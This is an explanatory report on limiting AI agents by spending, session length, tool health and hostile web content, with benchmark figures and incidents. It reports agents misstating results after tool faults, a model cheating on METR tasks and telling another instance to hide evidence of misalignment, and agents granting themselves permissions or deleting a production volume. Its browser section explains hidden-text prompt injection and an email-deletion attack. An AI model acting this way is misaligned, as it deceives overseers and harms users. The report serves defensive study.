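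### Limiting the loss

A deployer may argue that it doesn't need to predict counterparties as long as it limits how much money they can cost it. Shops do this with strangers by taking payment first. The agent in Project Vend eventually got a tool for collecting payment before it ordered anything, and it always had to check with a human before making a purchase.

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, whatever the counterparty says. One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but it had only $100 to spend, so the mistake could not have cost him much more. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from selling its user's belongings too cheaply, so an agent that sells also needs a minimum price.

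The agent may also spend nearly the whole cap. In Microsoft's negotiations, the buyers' agents usually paid close to the most their users would accept. A user who hopes to pay $70 but authorises $100 should expect to pay nearly $100.

Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for payments that agents start. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop the protocol. A mandate can give a seller evidence that a real user authorised the purchase, but it can't show that the purchase is a good one.

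Contract terms can make cheating less profitable. In BazaarBench, instructions to exploit others raised an agent's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues then recalculated, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice if it was missing or misdescribed and refuse to buy it. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under dishonest ones, so cheating added little. Real inspections miss some faults, and the simulation has no inspection for shipped goods, so the actual benefit of inspection would be smaller.

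With measures like these, a shop could write its limits by counterparty in the style of ISO 34503. The figures here are arbitrary.

- Mode: restrictive
- Include: sales to anyone at the listed price, with payment in advance
- Conditional: if the customer has logged in, discounts of up to 10% and no more than $20 a month
- Conditional: if the buyer is an agent, a signed mandate must cover the amount
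- Conditional: if a request would change prices or rules, it must come from a named manager through the staff login
- Exclude: hiring, and contracts for later delivery

A program can enforce the first five lines at the till without judging whether anybody is honest. The last line is harder to enforce because an agent can offer someone a job or agree to buy onions in an ordinary message, without calling a tool. The shop could state in its terms that nothing the agent writes is binding until an order goes through the till, but a court might not accept that.

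## From Bing Chat's turn limit to long-running agents: limits by session length

A shop can limit how much its agent spends in a conversation and also how long the conversation runs. Microsoft limited conversation length in February 2023 for Bing Chat, which it had launched in preview without any cap. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that long conversations sometimes confused the chatbot and led to strange or rude replies. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the context "so the model won't get confused".

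Microsoft soon raised the limit, first to six turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported, and then to 10 on 8 March (Digital Trends, 2023). By the end of March, the session limit had quadrupled in about six weeks to 20 turns, and the daily limit was 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

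Microsoft justified the original turn limit by saying that most users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The announcement included no error rates for the fifth or fiftieth turn, so nobody outside the company could tell how close the limit was to the point where the model became unreliable. The daily cap is harder to explain, because if clearing the context fixes the model's confusion, a user's tenth session of the day should be no worse than the first.

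### Five quantities

A limit of five turns would hardly restrain a software agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls after a single request. "Session length" can mean at least five things.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Turns or tool calls | A counter in the program that runs the agent |
| Text in the context | The same program counts tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Clock time | A clock |
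| The time the task would take a person | Someone has to estimate it or time people doing the task |
| Memory kept from earlier sessions | A program can count the entries and check their age, but not whether they are true |

A session can be long by one measure and very short by another. An agent that starts a backup and waits overnight for it to finish runs for ten hours, but it may make only three calls and read almost nothing. Another agent can load a 400-page contract in one call that takes seconds, although a lawyer would need days to read it.

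### Turns: a request in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 language models on six kinds of task, giving each request either as one complete message or in pieces over several turns. For example, a user might ask for a sales table, then say it should cover only France, then say it should exclude returns. Performance was 30–40% lower on average when the request came in pieces. The strongest models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, lost about as much as small ones, and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

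As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message. The models handled that, so splitting had not removed any information. The problem came from receiving the pieces one at a time, with the model's own earlier answers in between.

Many of these conversations were short. One experiment split requests into one to eight pieces, so its conversations would never have reached even Bing's later limit of 20 turns. A deployer would do better to have the agent restate the whole request once it is complete and start again from that restatement.

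The models in this test are now old, but Anthropic's replays of the Claude Mythos 5 incident suggest that a few turns can still matter in 2026. A reminder of which systems were in scope was less than half as effective when placed three turns before the end of the context as when placed at the end. The replays tested a single model in an unusual task, and they measured whether it obeyed a limit rather than how well it worked.

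### Text: what compression loses

Tool results accumulate in the context until it nears the maximum length the model can process. The surrounding program then has to make room. It can delete old tool results or use context compression, in which a model replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary.

Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens, and the program compresses the context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 180,000. From an empty context, the first compression comes after 90 calls and another follows every 85 calls, so a run of 500 calls goes through five. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a given instruction, the instruction has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving all five. These figures are arbitrary, and real summaries don't drop things at random. They will probably keep the user's main goal, but they can more easily lose a passing remark, such as "don't write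 to the client before Thursday", or the fact that a claim came from a stranger's email and not from the user.

Compression also makes the most obvious limit on text, a cap on the current context, ineffective. If the deployer sets that cap at 200,000 tokens, the agent in this example can run forever without reaching it. To limit session length, the deployer has to cap all the text since the session began, or the number of compressions.

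The program can store standing instructions outside the summary. Before a consequential action, it can reinsert them at the end of the context, where the reminder worked best for Mythos 5. Sensitivity labels, which only rise during a session, need the same treatment.

### Clock time: old information

An agent's information goes out of date while the agent is idle, even though the agent itself doesn't deteriorate. If it reads a stock level at nine in the morning and places an order at five in the afternoon, somebody may have sold the stock in between. A user may also have withdrawn a permission that the agent checked at the start. A limit on the age of each fact would deal with this more precisely than a limit on session length, since an agent can fetch a stock level again in a second.

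Clock time also adds up across agents. According to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. We can't infer the length of any one session from this figure because it combines many agents working in parallel, but the amount of agent work does affect how much a person can supervise.

### Task time: METR's horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, a logistic regression predicts each model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

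P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives exactly one half when *t* = *h*. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through 0.8.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply that β is about 0.81. On the same curve, the 90% horizon is about nine minutes and the 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

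The curve probably has the wrong shape at the short end. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much smaller than the increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten in time. For a deployer with tasks like METR's, lowering a limit from 30 minutes to 5 would exclude a lot of work and gain little reliability.

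Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at around 50 minutes. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was roughly 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model.

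*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

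### Why a week's horizon doesn't permit a week's run

A time horizon is measured in the hours a person would take to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon that is still running after five hours may well be stuck or attempting a much longer task.

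A 50% horizon is also the task length at which half the attempts fail, and the failures aren't evenly spread across tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A limit on task length doesn't distinguish between these groups.

The horizon also does not measure what an agent does when it fails. An agent that gives up without doing damage and one that deletes the database both score zero. An agent may also succeed by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends on how the evaluator treats runs in which it cheated.

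| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of the model's ability. The finding that the model cheated is more useful for setting a session limit, because a longer session gives such a model more time to look for shortcuts.

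METR's original tasks were also tidier than most work, because they had clear success criteria that a program could check and required no company-specific knowledge. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

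### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks agents on real tasks that the company's researchers delegated to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
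|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole increase. The kind of task made a bigger difference than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Part of that gap may come from differences in task length, but a deployer who could limit only the length or the kind of task should probably limit the kind.

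It is easy to confuse an agent's running time with hours of human effort. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours" needed at least one human intervention. Read literally, this describes running time, but the figures may have measured human effort, as OpenAI's November bands do. An operating domain that permits "tasks of up to eight hours" has the same ambiguity.

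The gap between tests and real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon on real work as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison converts one kind of score into another, and because staff may delegate vaguer tasks than any test would contain. Even if the ratios are several times too high, a company would be unwise to base its session limit on a public chart.

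### Memory: errors that outlast the session

Clearing Bing Chat's context fixed the problem because nothing carried over to the next session. Many agents now keep notes in a file or database, and the program adds the relevant ones to the context when a new session starts. The agent then doesn't have to relearn a customer's preferences or a company's naming rules, but any mistakes it wrote in the notes can carry over too.

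Suppose an airline's agent waives a cancellation fee once, because of a storm, and notes that the customer "is exempt from cancellation fees". In the next session, the agent has no access to the conversation about the storm, so it takes the note as fact and waives the fee again. The account now shows two waivers, which seem to confirm the note. A limit on session length would not prevent this, because it can happen even when every session is short and careful.

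The risk grows with the number of sessions that write to the same memory. If 1% of sessions save a false entry and nobody removes one, the chance of at least one false entry after 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An injection that reaches the memory is more useful to an attacker than one that affects a single session, because the text will return later without further effort.

A model can also pass on instructions to deceive, which are worse than mistakes. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR during the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A model could leave such instructions in a shared notes file as easily as it could send them in a direct message.

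A deployer can make memory safer by storing each entry with its source, date, sensitivity label and expiry date. An entry that read "Fee waived on 3 March because of the storm, by a supervisor" would not have misled the airline's agent. The deployer could also let the agent read memory freely but require a person or program to approve new entries that affect money or permissions. That is feasible for a few such entries a day, but hardly for every note a busy agent takes.

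### Speed, distance and fatigue

Session length seems closest to speed among the conditions in a car's ODD. Both describe the vehicle or agent more than its surroundings, and the operator can measure both continuously and set a limit on each. But while a car can slow down when it starts to rain, a session only gets longer, so the agent can't return to a safer length without losing information.

Distance, like session length, only accumulates. If every mile carried the same chance of a crash, doubling a journey would square the chance of finishing it safely. In OpenAI's figures, agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long, so by the same rule agents should complete about 0.46², or 21%, of them, but they completed 35%. Perhaps researchers delegate long tasks only when these look easy, or perhaps an agent that gets through the first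 half has understood the task and is likely to finish. In either case, a failure rate per hour would mislead a deployer. An agent's steps also depend on one another in a way that miles don't. A wrong turn early in a drive doesn't make later miles harder, but an agent may base a hundred calls on one misread file, and small tool faults can accumulate in the same way.

This decline during a session resembles driver fatigue, which rest cures much as clearing the context did for Bing. Lorry drivers in the European Union have to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. The same pause wouldn't help an agent, because the same text would still be in its context afterwards. An agent's performance depends on the text it has taken in, and a single misleading document in the first minute can do more harm than a day of routine work. Restarting an agent also erases everything it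 learned during the session except what somebody wrote down for it, whereas a driver still remembers the route after a rest.

### Easy to count, hard to set

Three of the five quantities can be measured with only a counter or a clock. The program that runs the agent can stop it at the 200th call without interpreting the conversation, and nothing a customer says can raise that limit. Two engineers with the same log will agree on whether the session was within its limit. Session length is the easiest dimension of an agent operating domain to measure. Even the target system is harder, because an agent or its deployer can mistake it for something else.

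Choosing the length of the limit is much harder. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a limit that suits a model in January could be far too strict for its successor in December. Forecasts don't help much. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, but GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week in November.

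The horizons also change when METR changes its methods. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published in late November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. The estimates are therefore more reliable for deciding how fast a limit should rise than for deciding where it should start.

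A standard that fixed a number of turns or hours would be out of date within months. It could instead require deployers to test each new model on their own tasks and set the limit no higher than the longest sessions in those tests. The limit would lapse when the model changed, as an Agent Reliability Profile does.

### Caps, checkpoints and restarts

A hard cap is the simplest way to enforce a limit, and the only one that works without anybody's judgement, but it can stop the agent halfway through a change. A deployer can avoid this by setting two thresholds. For example, after 180 calls the agent may only finish or undo what it has begun, and after 200 it stops. The count also has to include calls made by sub-agents, or the agent could escape the cap by delegating.

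At a checkpoint, the agent pauses but keeps its context, and a person decides whether it may go on. The autonomy envelope of Bensalem and colleagues includes the distance to the next checkpoint as a limit. People seem to contribute a lot at these points, since more than half of the successful long tasks in OpenAI's September figures needed their help. But checkpoints also take up people's time. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running time, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday come to about 25 agent-hours. Reviewing every agent-hour for ten minutes would take one person just over four hours a day. Placing checkpoints before actions that are hard to undo would take less of that time than placing them at regular intervals.

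Of the three, only a fresh restart removes a mistaken assumption from the context. The sharded conversations suggest that this works, because the same models did well when they received all the pieces in a single message. Restarting requires a handover note, which can lose details just as a compressed context can, but a person can read and correct a one-page note, which is impractical with 180,000 tokens of raw context.

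A deployer can get part of the benefit of a session limit without stopping the session. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown each output on its own recognised real systems far more often than the model had during the incident. Before a consequential action, the program could show a fresh copy only the proposed action and the latest output from the target system, and ask whether that system is live. The copy wouldn't have the reasons for the action, so it would sometimes flag legitimate work, and a person would have to decide those cases.

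## Tool failures and interface changes as degraded conditions

The longer a session runs, the more likely a tool is to fail. A tool can time out, return an incomplete answer or change its interface, and an agent that does well with working tools may do badly with faulty ones. The state of the tools is therefore another dimension of an agent's operating domain, and researchers measure its effect by breaking tools on purpose.

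### Errors and wrong answers

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, which are modelled on real services such as weather forecasts, share prices and flight bookings. The models attempted the tasks with working tools and under four kinds of fault. Some faults returned an error message, such as a timeout or a notice that the agent had exceeded its rate limit (the number of calls a service accepts in a given time). Others returned a correctly formatted answer that made no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. Both types could be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed.

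| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet with a warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Temporary error message | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Permanent error message | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Temporary wrong answer | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Permanent wrong answer | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

The warning in the agent's instructions was that tools might fail and that the agent should check whether their answers were coherent. With it, Sonnet did almost as well under temporary errors as with no faults. Even with the warning, temporary wrong answers reduced Gemini's successes by about two-fifths and Sonnet's by nearly two-thirds. Both sets of instructions also forbade the agent to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge, which may have discouraged it from questioning nonsensical answers. Stronger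 models released since then may do better.

A quarter of the tasks offered no alternative tool. If a fault in one of these tasks was permanent, the agent succeeded by stopping and reporting which step had failed.

### The blocked camera and the miscalibrated sensor

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested more specific faults on real files and databases, and recorded whether agents that failed admitted it. They ran 30 tasks with four models, the strongest of which were DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are their results for five of the nine faults.

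| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Admitted failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Network error | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Malformed data | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Incomplete data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

An error message is like a blocked-camera warning. The agent may be unable to finish the task, but it usually says so. Incomplete data are more like readings from a miscalibrated sensor, because nothing in them shows that they are wrong. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, the data were of a kind that the test could not degrade.

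Incomplete data were also the hardest fault to remedy. Telling the agents never to invent a value made no real difference. A monitor that combined a stronger model with program checks reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for incomplete data. It started supervising after the first error message, and incomplete data don't produce one. The tool's owner could help more by returning the total number of records with the data, so that a program could compare that total with the number received. *AgentCheck* (2026) also found that silent faults in data were a bigger weakness than crashes, across five agent configurations.

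A stale answer is even harder to notice than a nonsensical one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) altered web search results and counted how often the wrong value reached the agent's final answer. On average, 14 models adopted the wrong value 68% of the time when it had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The rate fell to 12.6% when the value was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still adopted the plausible values about half the time.

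Accepting a search result is often reasonable, because the agent searches to learn what has changed. But six models also trusted a code tool's calculations too much, adopting 40% of its wrong results but only 2% when the user supplied the same numbers. Across the search and code tests, agents that adopted a wrong value warned the user only 4% of the time.

Tools also return incomplete answers when nobody has tampered with them. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific databases and the software that connects them to agents. The agent generally disclosed that a service was unavailable, but often didn't mention that its results might have been cut short. Singh and colleagues picked databases with suspected problems, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

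### When the road no longer matches the map

An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's description, which lists what to send and what comes back. Suppose a shop's supplier renames the field "price" to "unit_price". An ordinary program would probably crash, while a language-model agent can read the new name and may carry on. If the supplier keeps the name but switches from dollars to cents, both the program and the agent will accept a price 100 times too high.

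There is less evidence about changed interfaces than about timeouts. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists changed interfaces among its faults but separately tests only timeouts, rate limits and partial answers. It found rate limits the most harmful, by 2.5 percentage points compared with a mixture of faults, but with 80 runs per setting that is a difference of two runs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects changed interfaces together with six other faults, including stale context.

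A platform can catch renamed fields by saving each tool's description and comparing it with the current one before a session starts. This won't catch the switch to cents. For that, the platform needs to make a call whose correct answer it already knows, as with the bank's made-up alert. It could request the price of a test product, for example.

### Sixty calls

If each call works 99.5% of the time and faults are independent, about 26% of 60-call sessions will have at least one fault (1 − 0.995⁶⁰).

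In 1,000 sessions of 60 calls each, if each call independently has a 0.5% chance of failing, about 300 of the 60,000 calls fail. About 223 sessions have exactly one failure and 37 have more than one. Retrying each failed call once fixes nearly all of these failures. The probability that a call and its retry both fail is 0.005², so this would happen in only about 0.15% of sessions.

Now suppose the same 300 failures come from outages in which every call fails, and sessions are short compared with outages. The failures then fall on about five sessions, each with 60 failed calls. Far fewer sessions are affected, but retrying doesn't help them. All the agents running at that moment also fail, so the people who are supposed to take over get all the cases at once.

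Real faults seem to cluster. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified 57,240 discussions from public projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the usable failures, 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed the cause. People are more likely to report a fault that persists, so the true share is probably lower. Injecting this mix of faults into 25 tasks reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the two open models tested, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than the one with 20 billion.

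Tools that run in the same cloud region can fail together. According to Amazon, on 20 October 2025 two automated processes interfered with each other and left the address record for DynamoDB, a database service, empty in Amazon's Virginia region. Programs could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service and a browser agent, went offline, and its chief executive blamed the Amazon outage. A deployer therefore can't multiply the failure rates of an agent's tools as if they were independent when they share a region. A backup tool in the same region would also have been little use.

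### Retry, switch, reduce or stop

Retrying suits temporary faults, but agents need a retry limit. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents reached the correct answer in only 11% of the runs where they repeated a visibly failing call three or more times on a permanent fault.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents recovered most often when one tool or a short sequence of tools could replace another, and less often as the number of possible routes grew. The program around the model also affects how an agent responds to a failure. Of the three programs that Iannillo and colleagues compared, one usually made a new plan with a different tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer.

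An agent that works around a fault can also cross a deliberate limit. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented their agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on tasks with a "permission denied" fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could give itself access to the file. They count this as recovery, which is fair in a sandbox where the denial is an artificial fault. On a company's server, the denial may mark the boundary of the agent's operating domain. The agent at PocketOS also treated a credentials problem as something to fix, and deleted a production volume. Deployers should therefore treat a refused permission as leaving the operating domain, and have the agent ask a person.

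An agent can often continue with a reduced task. If an airline's booking system is down, its agent can still answer questions about baggage and record what the customer wants. This resembles a car's degraded driving mode, but the agent has to tell the customer that it hasn't booked anything.

### Half a trip

Stopping is a minimal risk condition only if the agent has left nothing half done. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for nothing, although every tool worked.

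A fault makes the agent's task harder because the agent may not know whether its last action took effect. Suppose it has booked a hotel, and then its call to book a flight times out. Either the request never reached the airline, or the airline booked the flight and the reply got lost. If the agent books again, the user may pay twice. If it carries on, the user may have no flight. If it asks for a refund, it may be claiming money for a ticket it never bought. If it stops, the user is left with a hotel booking and possibly a flight.

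An idempotent call, which is safe to repeat, removes the danger of paying twice. The agent sends the same identifier with each attempt, and the airline ignores any attempt after the first success. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by interrupting or replaying actions such as adding an alert or updating a ticket. Simple systems carried out the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials, while a system with identifiers, a permanent log and a check of the target's records never did.

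When Xu turned off only the check, there were still no duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes the system couldn't determine whether the action had gone through. So the agent also needs a way to check with the airline whether the booking exists. These safeguards slow the system down. The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without a record, which left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made the recording fail. Xu built both the systems and the target, and many real services don't offer identifiers or a way to check.

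An undo step, such as cancelling a hotel booking, can bring the agent back to where it started, but it can't reverse what other people have done in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. An undo step is also a tool call, so it may fail in the same outage that made it necessary.

The agent can depend less on undo steps if it first compares the total price with the budget, then books whatever it can cancel, and buys the non-refundable ticket last. A hold that expires by itself is better than a booking the agent must cancel, because it lapses even if all the agent's tools fail, much as a lorry's spring brakes come on when the air pressure fails. If the agent has already bought the ticket and the trip is within budget, finishing the hotel booking may be safer than stopping.

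### Weather or equipment

ISO 34503 lists connectivity among the environmental conditions, and tool health seems to belong there too. Iannillo and colleagues treat a failing server as external to the agent. But a failed call can also result from a wrong argument from the agent or a malformed response that nothing on the agent's side checked, as *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out, so who can fix the problem depends on the cause.

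| Why the call failed | Where the cause lies | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The service is down | Surroundings | Its supplier |
| The credential has expired | System configuration | The deployer |
| The agent sent a wrong argument | The agent's own behaviour | The agent, with a corrected call |
| The deployer's agents made too many calls | Both surroundings and configuration | The deployer, by slowing the agents down or buying a larger allowance |

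For service outages, a deployer can set a limit on tool health, because a program can count errors and delays without involving the model. For example, if more than 5% of calls to a service have failed in the last ten minutes, the agent may finish or cancel existing bookings but not start new ones. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and the deployer would also need test calls with known answers to detect faults that produce no error.

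Unlike rain, an outage can get worse because of the agents. If a thousand of them retry every second, they may overload a service that is restarting. Each agent should therefore wait longer after every failure and add a random delay, so that they don't all call again at the same moment.

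## Browser agents: hostile content inside the permitted domain

Someone may write a web page to mislead an agent, whereas a broken tool misleads it by accident. The page may be on a site that the deployer has approved. This is a particular problem for browser agents, which use a web browser as their main tool. They read pages, click links and fill in forms, often while logged in to their users' accounts.

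### A recipe with an extra line

Suppose a user asks a browser agent for the ingredients of a leek soup, and the agent opens a recipe page. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to end their answer with a poem about turnips. Visitors see only the recipe, but the agent reads all the text, so the user gets a list of ingredients followed by a poem.

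The hidden line is a prompt injection, which works because the model receives the user's request and the page in the same context. The surrounding program can mark the page's boundaries, and developers train models not to follow instructions found inside them. But the model still has to classify each sentence, and it sometimes makes mistakes. An attacker would ask for something more harmful than a poem, such as copies of the user's emails.

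### Claude for Chrome in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a browser extension that let its Claude models act in their browsers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without added safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an attacker posing as the user's employer sent an email asking for "mailbox hygiene" and claiming that no further confirmation was necessary. The agent deleted the user's emails without asking.

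With new safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as form fields that people can't see and instructions in a tab's title. The safeguards reduced the rate for these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental autonomous mode. Normally the agent asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, and users could grant or withdraw its access to each site. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It also advised users to keep the agent away from sites with legal or medical information.

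The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

By November 2025, Anthropic was testing with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

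### The figures in 2026

Anthropic has retired the test that produced those results because none of its attacks work any more against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports on a harder test, with attacks from professional red-teamers (people who try to break a system to improve it). The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

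| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

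Opus 4.5 had the safeguards of November 2025, while the newer models had two current ones. Probes scan whatever a tool returns, and the program warns the model if they detect a likely attack. A classifier then compares each action the model proposes with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. According to Anthropic, the attacks that still got through to Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

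Anthropic's system cards, which report its test results for each model, show the same improvement. The Decoder, citing the card for Opus 5, reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It warns, however, that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

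How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on what the agent is connected to. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Interface type is therefore a useful dimension of an operating domain, and deployers can easily identify it.

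### ChatGPT Atlas and Comet

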